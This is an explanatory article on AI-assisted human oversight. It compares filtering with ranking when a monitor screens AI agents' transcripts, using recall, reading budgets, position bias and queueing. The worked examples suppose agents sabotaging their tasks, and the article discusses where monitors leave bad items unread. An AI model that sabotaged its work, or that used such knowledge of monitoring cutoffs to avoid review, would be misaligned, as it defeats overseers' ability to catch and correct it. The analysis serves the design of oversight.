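# Filtering versus ranking in AI-assisted human oversight

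## What it means for an AI to filter or rank what people review

In human oversight of AI, people examine what AI systems do and step in when something is wrong. There is usually far more to examine than people can read. Suppose a company runs AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, with little supervision. In a week the agents produce 10,000 transcripts, each a step-by-step record of one task, and the company's human overseer has time to read 200. Another AI can read all 10,000 first. It can then filter them, hiding most and passing on the rest, or rank them, sorting all of them with the most suspicious at the top.

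Filtering means the AI removes items, so that the person does not see them or is not allowed to choose them. Ranking means the AI puts all the items in order and removes none. A filter is strict if the overseer cannot reach a removed transcript, and lenient if the overseer can do so with some effort, such as by searching an archive. The items left after filtering form a shortlist, which the AI may show with or without an order. The number of items that people have time to examine, here 200, is their reading budget. The cutoff is the score or rank below which items go unexamined, whether a rule sets it or the overseer runs out of time.

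Filtering and ranking can use the same scores. Suppose the AI gives each of 10,000 transcripts a suspicion score. A filter passes on the 200 with the highest scores, while a ranking lists all 10,000 from highest to lowest. An overseer who reads only the top 200 sees the same transcripts either way. Ranking also lets the overseer open the other 9,800, which a strict filter withholds, though the value of that access depends on whether people use it.

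Expert systems, an older technology that reasons from stored specialist knowledge, can also either rank or filter what people review. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes expert systems that work out what might be wrong from imprecise information. Some show the operator a set of plausible diagnoses, each with a degree of belief. Others show only the diagnosis with the largest degree of belief. The reasoning behind the two displays may be identical, but the second gives the operator no alternatives to weigh.

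### Choice tasks and screening tasks

Whether removing items does damage depends heavily on the person's task. In a choice task, the person picks the best of several options, such as five draft answers. In a screening task, the person must find all the rare bad items in a large collection, as the overseer with the transcripts must.

Removing poor options can help someone choose. Suppose a person working alone picks the best of five drafts 60% of the time. A filter removes two drafts and keeps the best one in 95% of cases. If the best draft is among the remaining three, the person picks it 80% of the time. The person's overall success rate rises to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, even though the filter sometimes removes the best draft. When it does, the second-best draft may be nearly as good.

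In screening, finding some bad items does not make up for missing others, because each is a separate incident. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 transcripts record an agent sabotaging its task, which makes the prevalence (the share of items of the kind sought) 0.2%. If a strict filter passes 200 transcripts to the overseer, including 15 of the 20, the overseer will miss the other five however carefully they read. Recall, the share of all bad items that reviewers find, therefore cannot exceed 75%.

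That filter is still much better than no AI at all, since 200 transcripts drawn at random would contain, on average, 0.4 of the 20. A fairer comparison is with a ranking built on the same scores, which would put the five transcripts the filter missed somewhere below position 200. The overseer would probably miss them there too, but could still find one by following a colleague's tip, checking at random or reading further down the list on a spare afternoon.

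### Monitors, red teams and raters

Three kinds of oversight work raise the question in practice.

A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads what an agent does and scores how suspicious it looks, either while the agent is running or afterwards from transcripts. People then investigate the cases the monitor brings to their attention and decide whether the agent misbehaved, made an honest error or did nothing wrong. Monitoring is a form of screening, and the misbehavior it screens for is usually very rare.

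A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers or ordinary users do. Its members may try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, or trick an agent into leaking a password. Some red teams use AI models to generate thousands of attacks, and someone then has to work out which results are real, which are serious and which repeat a known flaw.

Human raters score or compare a model's outputs, and developers use these ratings to train and evaluate models. A rater who picks the best of several answers is doing a choice task, while a rater who looks for rare harmful answers in a large batch is screening. A filter that works well for a choice task may work poorly for screening.

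### Where the design question comes from

The question of how far a machine should narrow what a person sees is much older than language models and belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and includes a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human about it.

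The scale is well known for a step at which the computer narrows the alternatives to a few. That step appears in a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992 and Inagaki reproduces, in which the computer offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2 and "narrows the selection down to a few" at level 3. The 1978 version has no such step, judging by the transcription in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024). In that version, the computer "helps by determining the options" at level 2, and at level 3 it also suggests one, which the human need not follow. Neither version has a step for ranking the options.

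Under the older wording, a computer that determines the options may have left some out without the human knowing. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, use this point to criticize the whole idea of levels. They ask "who holds the power in this relationship?" when whoever fetches the options can also filter them, and the person receiving them cannot find out what the original options were. This is strict filtering, and although fetching options seems a lesser job than selecting one, a low level number is not good evidence that the human is in charge.

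Johnson and colleagues also recover the title of the original table, which limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". The scale therefore describes something close to a choice task, in which one decision among some options leads to one action. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Screening fits the scale awkwardly. The nearest match for a strict filter over agent transcripts is level 9 in the 1978 wording, where the computer does the whole job and decides what the human should be told, because the agents have already acted and an AI decides which of their actions a person hears about. So a filter that counts as level 3 when someone is choosing among drafts looks more like level 9 when someone is looking for sabotage.

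*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. Within information acquisition, the paper distinguishes organising from filtering. Organising means sorting incoming items into a priority list or highlighting some of them, while keeping the raw information visible. Filtering, which the paper treats as more complex, brings only selected items to the operator's attention and may not keep the others in view.

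*Algorithms in the court*, a survey of how fair people find automation in judicial decisions, does not keep that order. It uses a scale with a computer that "offers filtering" at the low end and one that filters and prioritises what it displays at the high end. The verbs may explain the difference. A filter that is offered is a search tool the judge can switch on and off, whereas a filter that runs before the judge sees anything has already made a selection on the judge's behalf. A reviewer cannot tell from the word "filtering" in a product description which kind they have.

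There are good reasons to filter, some of which human-factors researchers learned from accidents. Inagaki notes that one lesson of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident was that some alarms are better suppressed in certain circumstances, because giving the operator every piece of information can itself cause trouble. Airliners do this when an engine catches fire during takeoff. The fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches a set height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the speed at which the pilots must commit to taking off. But this filter only briefly delays a known type of alarm, under a rule that engineers wrote in advance. An AI that discards 9,800 transcripts makes a separate judgment about each one without any person having looked at it, and under strict filtering the overseer never sees the discarded transcripts.

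Software now commonly offers people a reduced set of options. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software in which a person and an artificial agent explore data together through charts. In 20 of the 36 papers it reviewed, the agent offers a few options instead of all the possibilities. The count doesn't measure whether this helped users make better choices.

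Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also objects that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. AI-assisted oversight supports this separation. An AI does as much work ranking 10,000 transcripts as filtering them, since it must score every transcript either way, but the overseer keeps access to the whole collection only if the AI ranks them.

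### Five measures of preserved judgment

"Preserving human judgment" can mean several things, and a design that does well on one may do badly on another. Five of them can be measured.

- Accuracy of the final decision is how often the person, working with the AI, gets the right answer. For screening, recall is the more telling figure. At a prevalence of 0.2%, an overseer who calls every transcript harmless is right 99.8% of the time and finds nothing.
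- Counterfactual harm is the share of cases a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the AI's help. It can hide behind a good average. If a person gets 60 cases in 100 right alone and 75 with the AI, the gain of 15 may consist of 25 rescued cases and 10 spoiled ones, and the counterfactual harm is then 10%.
- Ability to reach an item the AI rates low is partly a fact about the software: whether the person can open the item at all, and in how many steps. Records of use add how often anybody does.
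- Independence from the AI's view is the degree to which people's assessments remain their own. The threat to it is anchoring, the pull of the AI's displayed order, score or advice on the person's own assessment. Researchers can measure it by giving the same items to reviewers who see the AI's scores and to reviewers who do not.
- Ability to check afterwards what was missed depends on whether anyone kept the unread items. If so, reviewers can read an audit sample, a set of items drawn at random from below the cutoff, and estimate how many bad ones remain there. A strict filter can pass this test if an auditor has access that the daily reviewer lacks.

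Independence is the quality people most easily confuse with accuracy. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues tried to stop people from over-relying on an AI's recommendations, for instance by making them commit to a decision before they saw the advice. These measures slightly reduced over-reliance, and people rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations, but their performance on the task showed no statistically significant change. Participants also liked these versions least. A designer who measured only accuracy and user preference would have missed the reduction in over-reliance and dropped the measures.

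Miller also gives a reason to doubt that ranking always interferes less with people's judgment than filtering does. Miller's criteria for good decision support include helping people narrow down the list of realistic options. Miller worries more about recommendations, because people fixate on them and look for evidence in their favour. A ranking is partly a recommendation, since one item has to come first. An unordered shortlist removes options but does not reveal which of the remaining ones the AI prefers.

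Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who supervise automated systems but seldom engage with the task lose skill, become less sensitive to important signals and grow complacent. A team that tests its reviewers' independence in the first week may therefore get a better result than it would a year later.

These measures can conflict. A strict filter that removes poor options may raise accuracy in a choice task, but it also prevents the reviewer from seeing some items. Hiding the AI's scores protects the reviewer's independence, but it can lower accuracy when the scores are better than the reviewer's own guesses.

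## How limited reading time turns a ranking into a cutoff

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, writes the limit on review as V × L ≤ C. The number of items that need review (V) times the time one careful review takes (L) must not exceed the time reviewers have (C). At 12 minutes a transcript, an overseer can read 200 in a 40-hour week. Reading all of the week's 10,000 transcripts would take 2,000 hours, or 50 people working full time.

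The AI scores every transcript. Software then either sorts the transcripts by score or passes on only those above some cutoff, and the overseer reads until time runs out. If the overseer has time to read B transcripts, reading a ranking strictly in order down to place B selects the same set as a filter that keeps the top B, whether B is 200 or any other number.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) consider a company that can check only a fixed number of a language model's answers before releasing the rest. Only the order of the AI's scores affects which answers the company checks, so doubling every score changes nothing. The order of the answers far below the cutoff doesn't matter either, although it affects AUROC, a common measure of rankings. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item ranks above a randomly chosen good one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a given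 prevalence of bad items, AUROC is a rescaled average of recall (the share of bad items caught) over every budget from 0 to 100%. In one test on school mathematics problems, AUROC did not establish a difference between a model's own judgment of its answers and a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Yet with a budget of 5% of the answers, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. A company choosing a monitor for an overseer who reads 2% of transcripts should therefore compare the monitors' recall at a 2% budget.

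In *Information filtering and information retrieval*, Belkin and Croft (1992) found that, at an abstract level, filtering and search have almost identical parts and processes. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* explains why the same ranking can work for every cutoff. If the AI sorts items by their probability of being relevant, then wherever the reader stops, the items above that point are the best selection the data allow.

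Choosing where to stop also means weighing missed cases against wasted readings. If the transcript at rank 200 has a 1% chance of recording sabotage, someone who deliberately stops there is treating one missed case as about 99 times as bad as one wasted reading. An overseer who stops because the week is over has not made that comparison. Van Rijsbergen's result also assumes that the relevance of one item does not depend on the others. If 60 of the top 200 transcripts record the same fault in the same tool, reading the sixtieth adds little, and a transcript from further down might be a better use of the 12 minutes.

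### What a ranking still leaves to the reader

A ranking is equivalent to a filter only if the overseer reads straight down the list and stops when time runs out. With a ranking, they can also skip near-duplicates, jump ahead on a tip, or keep reading in a quiet week, so the cutoff moves with the workload. A filter that passes only 200 items leaves them nothing more to read when they have spare time. A ranking also shows them the AI's order within the top 200.

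Whoever sets a filter's rule is responsible for where reading stops, whereas a ranking leaves that decision to the reader. In practice the reader may have little choice, because a manager who allots 40 hours has already set the cutoff at 200 items. Software can also make the cut, which turns the ranking into a filter. *Learning to Truncate Ranked Lists for Information Retrieval* (2021) is part of a body of research on finding the best place to cut a ranked list, some of which estimates how the scores of relevant and irrelevant items are distributed.

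### Expected recall

A reader finds a bad item only by examining it and then recognising it as bad. For a collection with n bad items,

expected recall = (1/n) × Σ e(rᵢ) × dᵢ

where the sum runs over the bad items, rᵢ is the rank of bad item i, e(rᵢ) is the chance that the reader examines an item at that rank, and dᵢ is the chance that the reader recognises the item after opening it. Under a fixed cutoff, e is 1 above the line and 0 below it.

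The table applies this to the 10,000 transcripts by comparing three ways to spend 200 readings. Twenty of the transcripts are bad, and 15 of those are in the top 200. The recognition rate is 80% in all three cases. In the middle pattern, attention falls gradually, with the overseer reading all of the first 100 transcripts, half of the next 100 and a quarter of the next 200. The numbers are illustrative.

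| Ranks | Bad transcripts | Share read: fixed cutoff | Share read: gradual fall | Share read: at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 101–200 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 2% |
| 201–400 | 2 | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| 401–10,000 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| **Bad transcripts read, on average** | | 15 | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| **Expected recall** | | 60% | 54% | 1.6% |

The gradual reader has some chance of catching the two bad transcripts just below rank 200, but finds fewer overall, because 50 readings move from a stretch with four bad transcripts per 100 to one with one per 100. Spreading attention this way helps only if the AI has ordered the transcripts so badly that bad ones are more common in the lower stretch. Eye-tracking studies of search results show that people's attention to lists does tend to fall with rank.

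The unread pile will look clean in all three cases. Gulati and Wunder show that the rate of bad items among the unread equals the prevalence times the share of bad items left unread, divided by the share of all items left unread. For the fixed cutoff, that is 0.2% × 0.25 / 0.98, or about one in 2,000. For random reading, it stays at one in 500. An overseer would need a large audit sample to tell those two piles apart, even though an overseer using the fixed cutoff finds 60% of the bad transcripts and one reading at random finds almost none.

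A reviewer's recognition rate may not stay at 80% all week. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews (the reviewer's capacity) and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions by AI agents. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, sending every action for review let 39% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 22% when 72% of the actions were sent. That result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people.

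Even mild fatigue makes order matter when the overseer reads the whole set. Suppose a ranking puts 11 bad transcripts in the first 100 and 4 in the second 100, and the overseer recognises 90% of the bad transcripts in the first 100 they read and 50% in the second. Reading in ranked order then finds 11 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5, or 11.9 on average, while reading the same 200 in shuffled order finds 15 × 0.7, or 10.5. So a ranking and an unordered filter can differ in recall even when the overseer reads the same transcripts under both.

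### When the volume doubles

A filter can forward every item above a fixed score, or it can forward a fixed number of the highest-scoring items. If that number is 200, the two methods select the same transcripts in a week when exactly 200 score above the threshold. The next week, the agents produce 20,000 transcripts with the same mix, including 40 bad ones.

Now 400 transcripts pass the fixed threshold, 30 of them bad, but the overseer can still read only 200. If the overseer reads them in the order they arrive, they will see about 15 bad ones and recognise 12, so recall drops from 60% to 30%. They could instead spend six minutes on each transcript and cover all 400 less carefully.

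Under a fixed budget, the overseer still receives 200 transcripts and may not notice a change. But those 200 are now the top 1% of 20,000 rather than the top 2% of 10,000, so a transcript needs a higher score to be read. The 200 contain 22 of the 40 bad transcripts, and the overseer recognises 17.6 of those on average. Findings have risen from 12 to 17.6, but recall has fallen from 60% to 44% and missed cases have risen from 8 to 22.4. A manager who counts only findings would think that oversight had improved. *Flow-by-Flow* argues more generally that undetected errors rise with volume, but institutions can respond only to the errors they detect.

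With a fixed budget, an overseer can also read a transcript one week and leave an identical one unread the next, because more transcripts rank above it. *Thresholding Ranked List* makes the same point about document search, where how a system should treat a document with a 50% chance of being relevant depends on how many documents have a higher chance.

Code reviewers have faced an overload like the one a threshold can cause. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that set out to double the number of code changes per engineer by using AI. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which engineers later reverted changes stayed flat, so the lighter review did no visible harm by that measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*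 (2026), which analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes per quarter in open-source AI projects, also found that human review declined as signs of AI-written code increased.

A threshold can overload people even when there are fewer cases to check. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counted the alerts from a model that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts per day rose by 43% because the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. A new version of a monitor that scored everything ten points higher would also put many more items over a threshold, whereas people who read a fixed number of the top-ranked items would see the same ones as before.

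*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a cutoff that adjusts to the queue. Its algorithm sends a social media post to human reviewers only if the expected harm of relying on the AI's decision outweighs the delay the post would cause for other posts, which the algorithm estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. This keeps reviewers from being overloaded in busy periods or idle in quiet ones. The algorithm is still a filter, since nobody reviews the posts it does not send. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

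### When a low rank means a wait

If reviewers can eventually clear the queue, an item with a low rank waits longer but still reaches a person. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, model software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The average wait for patients who have the disease is

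W₊ × Se + W₋ × (1 − Se)

where Se is the share of those patients whose scans the software flags, and W₊ and W₋ are the average waits for flagged and unflagged scans. For one busy radiologist and software that flags 95% of diseased patients, the model predicts an average saving of about 36 minutes. The other 5% wait longer than they would have without the software, but the radiologist still reads their scans.

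Those longer waits grow steeply as reviewers approach their capacity. *Triage effectiveness*, a paper on emergency departments, uses the standard formula for the average wait in priority class i:

Wᵢ = (ρ/μ) / [(1 − ρ₁ − … − ρᵢ₋₁) × (1 − ρ₁ − … − ρᵢ)]

Here μ is the number of cases a reviewer handles per unit of time, ρ is the total load as a share of capacity, and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the loads from each class, starting with the most urgent. If an overseer takes 12 minutes per transcript and reads the most suspicious fifth first, then at 80% load the average wait is 11 minutes for the suspicious transcripts and 57 minutes for the rest. At 98% load, the averages rise to 15 minutes for the suspicious transcripts and about 12 working hours for the rest.

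Once new items arrive as fast as reviewers can handle them, the expected wait has no limit. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, adds that review can fail well before that point, if the wait is so long that nobody can still reverse the agent's action. It requires the system to treat an action as denied when nobody can review it in time. The company with 10,000 transcripts a week and time for 200 has a load of 5,000%, so most of its transcripts rank too low to ever be reviewed.

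A deadline can also turn a ranking into a cutoff. Meta orders posts for human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to break the rules. *Image of gender-based violence* (2023), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, concerns a post mocking a woman who had been beaten. A user reported the post three times in February 2023. No moderator got to it within 48 hours, so Meta automatically closed the reports and the post stayed up. Meta did not agree that the post broke its rules until the Board took up the case.

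### Whether ranking removes nothing

A ranking leaves every transcript in the archive, but people may never read many of them. Under the fixed cutoff, the 9,800 transcripts below rank 200 have no chance of being examined, so recall that week is the same as if the company had deleted them.

The best defence of ranking is that its mistakes remain correctable. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, maintains a public database of software vulnerabilities and adds details such as severity scores to the entries. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 15, 2026, NIST has prioritised vulnerabilities that meet certain criteria and labelled the rest "lowest priority", with no date for analysis. All of them stay in the database. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some serious vulnerabilities, and it lets anyone request an analysis by email. A security team that knows a neglected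 vulnerability matters can therefore ask NIST to analyse it, though NIST promises to do so only as resources allow.

This defence depends on readers having information that the AI's scores lack. In the worked example, an overseer who spends four spare hours reading 20 transcripts beyond rank 200 can expect to find 0.16 more bad ones. With a colleague's tip that leads straight to one of the five unread bad transcripts, the overseer can expect to find 0.8 more in 12 minutes. The overseer could also follow that tip under a lenient filter with a searchable archive. So for catching mistakes later, keeping the unread transcripts and letting people open them matters more than displaying them in a ranked list.

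## How position in a list affects what people look at and choose

Position bias is the tendency to examine or choose an item because of its place in a list, whatever its merit. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, cite figures from February 2017 in which the first three search results received 62.3% of all clicks and the first page 88.6%. Those figures don't show that rank itself matters, because a good search engine puts the best results first and people might choose the same results however they were ordered. If overseers share this bias, a bad transcript at rank 150 can go unread even when they have time to read the top 200.

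### Two models of how people read a list

The examination hypothesis treats a click as two events: the person looks at the item, and then judges it relevant. Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010), in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*, write the chance of a click on document d at position j as

c(d, j) = g(d) × p(j)

Here g(d) is the chance that people click document d when it is in first place, and p(j) is the chance that they examine position j, relative to first place. The formula for expected recall has the same structure.

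The cascade model, which Craswell and colleagues proposed, describes someone who reads from the top, clicks the first item that looks relevant and stops. This person reaches position j only after rejecting everything above it, so

c(d, j) = g(d) × (1 − g(d₁)) × … × (1 − g(dⱼ₋₁))

where d₁ to dⱼ₋₁ are the documents higher up.

Suppose an overseer sees a list of five equally suspicious transcript summaries and, after reading any one of them, has a 30% chance of opening the full transcript. Suppose also that the chance of examining each summary is 30% lower than for the one above it. The two models then predict the same behaviour, and the overseer is about four times as likely to open the top transcript as the bottom one. The models make different predictions if the first summary is replaced by a much more suspicious one, whose transcript the overseer would open 80% of the time.

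| Position | Chance of opening: five equal summaries, either model | Chance of opening: strong summary on top, examination hypothesis | Chance of opening: strong summary on top, cascade model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 21% | 21% | 6% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 7% | 7% | 2% |

Under the examination hypothesis, the strong case doesn't affect whether the overseer looks at the four below it, but the cascade model predicts that the overseer will usually stop after opening the strong case and not see the others. An overseer who finds one clear case of sabotage and spends the rest of the day on it is behaving as the cascade model predicts. The better the AI is at putting such a case first, the less of the list that overseer will read.

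Neither model fits real users perfectly. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, studied Thumbtack, a website where people look for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. Some visitors contacted several professionals from one list, and others gave up before the end without contacting any. A literal cascade model allows neither behaviour. When visitors contacted exactly two professionals, they contacted the lower-ranked one first about 30% of the time. Gollapudi and Panigrahy concede that people may skip the lower positions because they have already seen a good result, which the examination hypothesis's formula does not account for.

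### Separating position from merit

Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of relevance by putting results in the wrong order and seeing where people click. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) summarises two such experiments. When Joachims and colleagues reversed a page of search results, the top position still received 15% of clicks and the bottom position 5%, although the best result was now at the bottom. In Keane and colleagues' experiment, the shares were 40% and 10%. Reversal did raise the bottom position's share, from 2% to 5% in the first experiment and from 0% to 10% in the second, so some people looked further down for a better result. Joachims and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes and found that they worked down the list in order and were more likely to look at lower results when the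 higher ones were less relevant. In another eye-tracking study, *In Google We Trust* (Pan and colleagues, 2007), students favoured links near the top even when the summaries there were less relevant.

Collins and colleagues ran a much larger test on two services for researchers, the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef. Over five months in 2017, the services showed users ten million recommendations of related articles in lists of six, and software shuffled about half of the lists at random. Shuffling made the articles equally relevant, on average, at every position, so users without a position bias would click all six positions equally often. On Sowiport, the expected click rate was 0.123% at each position, but the rate at the top was 0.189%, or 53% higher. On JabRef, the top rate was 1.276% against an expected 0.683%, or 87% higher.

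Users still responded to merit. The article the system considered most relevant attracted about 29% more clicks than usual for whatever position the shuffle gave it. Articles drawn at random from the whole Sowiport collection had a click rate of only 0.012%, about a tenth of the rate for ordinary recommendations. Being a sensible recommendation therefore mattered far more than being at the top. Position has most influence when the items look similar in merit, which may well be true of the 200 transcripts that an AI considers most suspicious out of 10,000. These results may not apply to overseers, however. Users clicked only about one recommendation in 800 because they were glancing at suggestions beside their real work, whereas reviewing the list is an overseer's main task.

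In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) used data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether customers clicked on it, but among the hotels they clicked on, it did not affect which one they booked. If overseers are like these customers, a low rank mainly makes them less likely to open a transcript and has little effect on their verdict once they have read it.

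Shuffling whole lists makes a service worse for its users, so Thumbtack only swapped neighbours. In half of its searches, software chose one of 11 pairs of positions, such as first and second, and exchanged the two professionals. This helps separate the effect of position from differences between professionals. Suppose professional A normally comes first and B second. In first place, 20% of visitors would contact A and 10% would contact B, and any professional receives 60% as many contacts in second place as in first. Without swaps, A's rate is 20% and B's is 6%, so second place seems to get a professional only 30% as many contacts as first. With swaps, B's rate in first place is 10% and A's in second place is 12%. The two professionals then average 15% in first place and 9% in second, which gives the true figure of 60%.

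Thumbtack had been making this mistake. Demsyn-Jones found a large position bias that fell steeply over the first few places, but it was much smaller than the company's earlier estimates, which came from data without random swaps. Those estimates had counted part of the professionals' quality as an effect of rank. The experiment did little harm. The proportion of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower in the half with swaps, a difference that could be due to chance.

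The overestimate had also affected Thumbtack's rankings. Its software used past contacts to predict which professionals people would want, and gave extra weight to contacts at low positions to correct for position bias. Because it overestimated the bias, it gave these contacts too much weight. A new version with the corrected figures raised the proportion of visitors who contacted a professional by 1.6%, although it also included other changes. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes the wider problem as a feedback loop, in which a system decides what people see and then learns from what they do with it. A monitor that learns from overseers' findings could create the same loop. If overseers seldom open low-ranked transcripts, the monitor gets few examples of bad transcripts that it ranked too low.

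### When order changes opinions

The order of search results can also affect what people think after reading some of them. Epstein and Robertson reported five experiments on this in 2015, in a paper that Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to a US Senate committee. Participants read about election candidates through a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but the order differed.

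The largest American experiment asked 2,100 participants to choose between two Australian politicians, Gillard and Abbott, whom most of them barely knew. Before searching, between 45% and 48% of each group said they would vote for Gillard. Afterwards, the share was 70% among people whose list of results began with pages favouring Gillard, 54% among those whose list alternated between the candidates, and 33% among those whose list began with pages favouring Abbott. To disguise the slant, the experimenters put a page favouring the other candidate in third place, and 91% of the people with slanted lists showed no sign of noticing it.

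Epstein and Robertson's main measure, "vote manipulation power", makes this effect look larger than it was. Of the 1,400 people shown slanted lists, 701 supported the candidate their list favoured before seeing it, and 961 did afterwards. Dividing the increase of 260 by the original 701 gives 37.1%, but the increase is only 19% of everyone who saw a slanted list. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that the measure adds together shifts towards opposing candidates, when a real search engine would favour only one of them. This matters most in the experiment closest to a real decision, in which 2,150 Indian voters looked up three well-known candidates during the 2014 national election. The measure there was 10.6%, but Zweig calculates that the lists moved only 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. Zweig also shows that the measure can exceed 100% with three candidates. The often-quoted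 claim that slanted results can shift 80% of some groups comes from searching many subgroups for the largest effect.

Later experiments that Epstein helped to run have reproduced the basic result. Epstein and colleagues had 3,600 people look up the candidates for British prime minister in 2015 and obtained 39.0% on the same measure. A banner warning that the ranking favoured one candidate cut this to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result, showing which candidate it favoured, cut it to 13.8% and led people to spend more time on lower-ranked results. Without a warning, the few people who noticed the slant shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not, perhaps because they trusted the search engine's order. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence,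 fracking or the origins of homosexuality, and measured shifts of between 17.8% and 30.9%.

These experiments do not establish that people give more weight to what they read first, because the 30 results were spread over five pages, and someone who read only the first page of a slanted list saw mostly one side. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) removed this imbalance by giving 364 people a single page of ten results, five on each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist, and varying only the order. People's attitudes moved by about one point on a seven-point scale whichever order they saw. The data favoured the hypothesis of no order effect by a factor of about 8.6. However, the main test measured how far attitudes moved and ignored the direction, so it could have missed an effect if a slanted order sent more people towards the favoured side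 without moving them further.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) also found that the level of bias in search results did not affect how people's attitudes changed. But people clicked on more results and looked further down the list when the results opposed their views. With the hotel data, these studies suggest that order influences opinions mostly by determining what people read. If so, order would influence an overseer who reads the whole shortlist less than one who reads only items near the top, though a displayed rank or score may still anchor the overseer's judgment of each item.

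### What happened when researchers reranked social media feeds

Feeds are a good test of whether ranking leaves people free to see everything, because people can still reach a low-ranked post by scrolling. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. In one part of the experiment, with 727 participants, the treatment group had posts with at least four of these signs moved far down their feeds, while a control group kept the original order.

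The treated group saw 91% fewer of the posts than the control group, although the software deleted nothing and people could still reach the posts by scrolling far enough. For most practical purposes, the reranking worked as a filter. It also had a small effect on attitudes. After a week, the treated group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, adding such posts to people's feeds made them 2.5 degrees colder. In the study, 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X.

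*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) compared ranking with filtering. Some people saw a feed that moved hostile posts down, while others saw a feed that removed them. Both feeds reduced hostility towards the other party. That fits with the experiment on X, since people who rarely scroll far see much the same posts in either feed.

Longer experiments have found smaller effects or none. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms for six months around the same election. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Three of the five algorithms added or replaced posts, so this average does not measure reordering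 alone. Of the two that only reordered posts, the one that moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down had a statistically significant effect by itself. Stray and colleagues also cite earlier large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which showing posts chronologically, or moving like-minded sources down, had no effect on polarisation.

The two-degree shift in party feeling came from reading political posts and has no obvious equivalent in an overseer's investigation of transcripts. The 91% drop in exposure is more relevant because it concerns how far down a list people read, though these people were reading at leisure and had not been told to reach the end.

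### Why the bias is stronger in some lists than others

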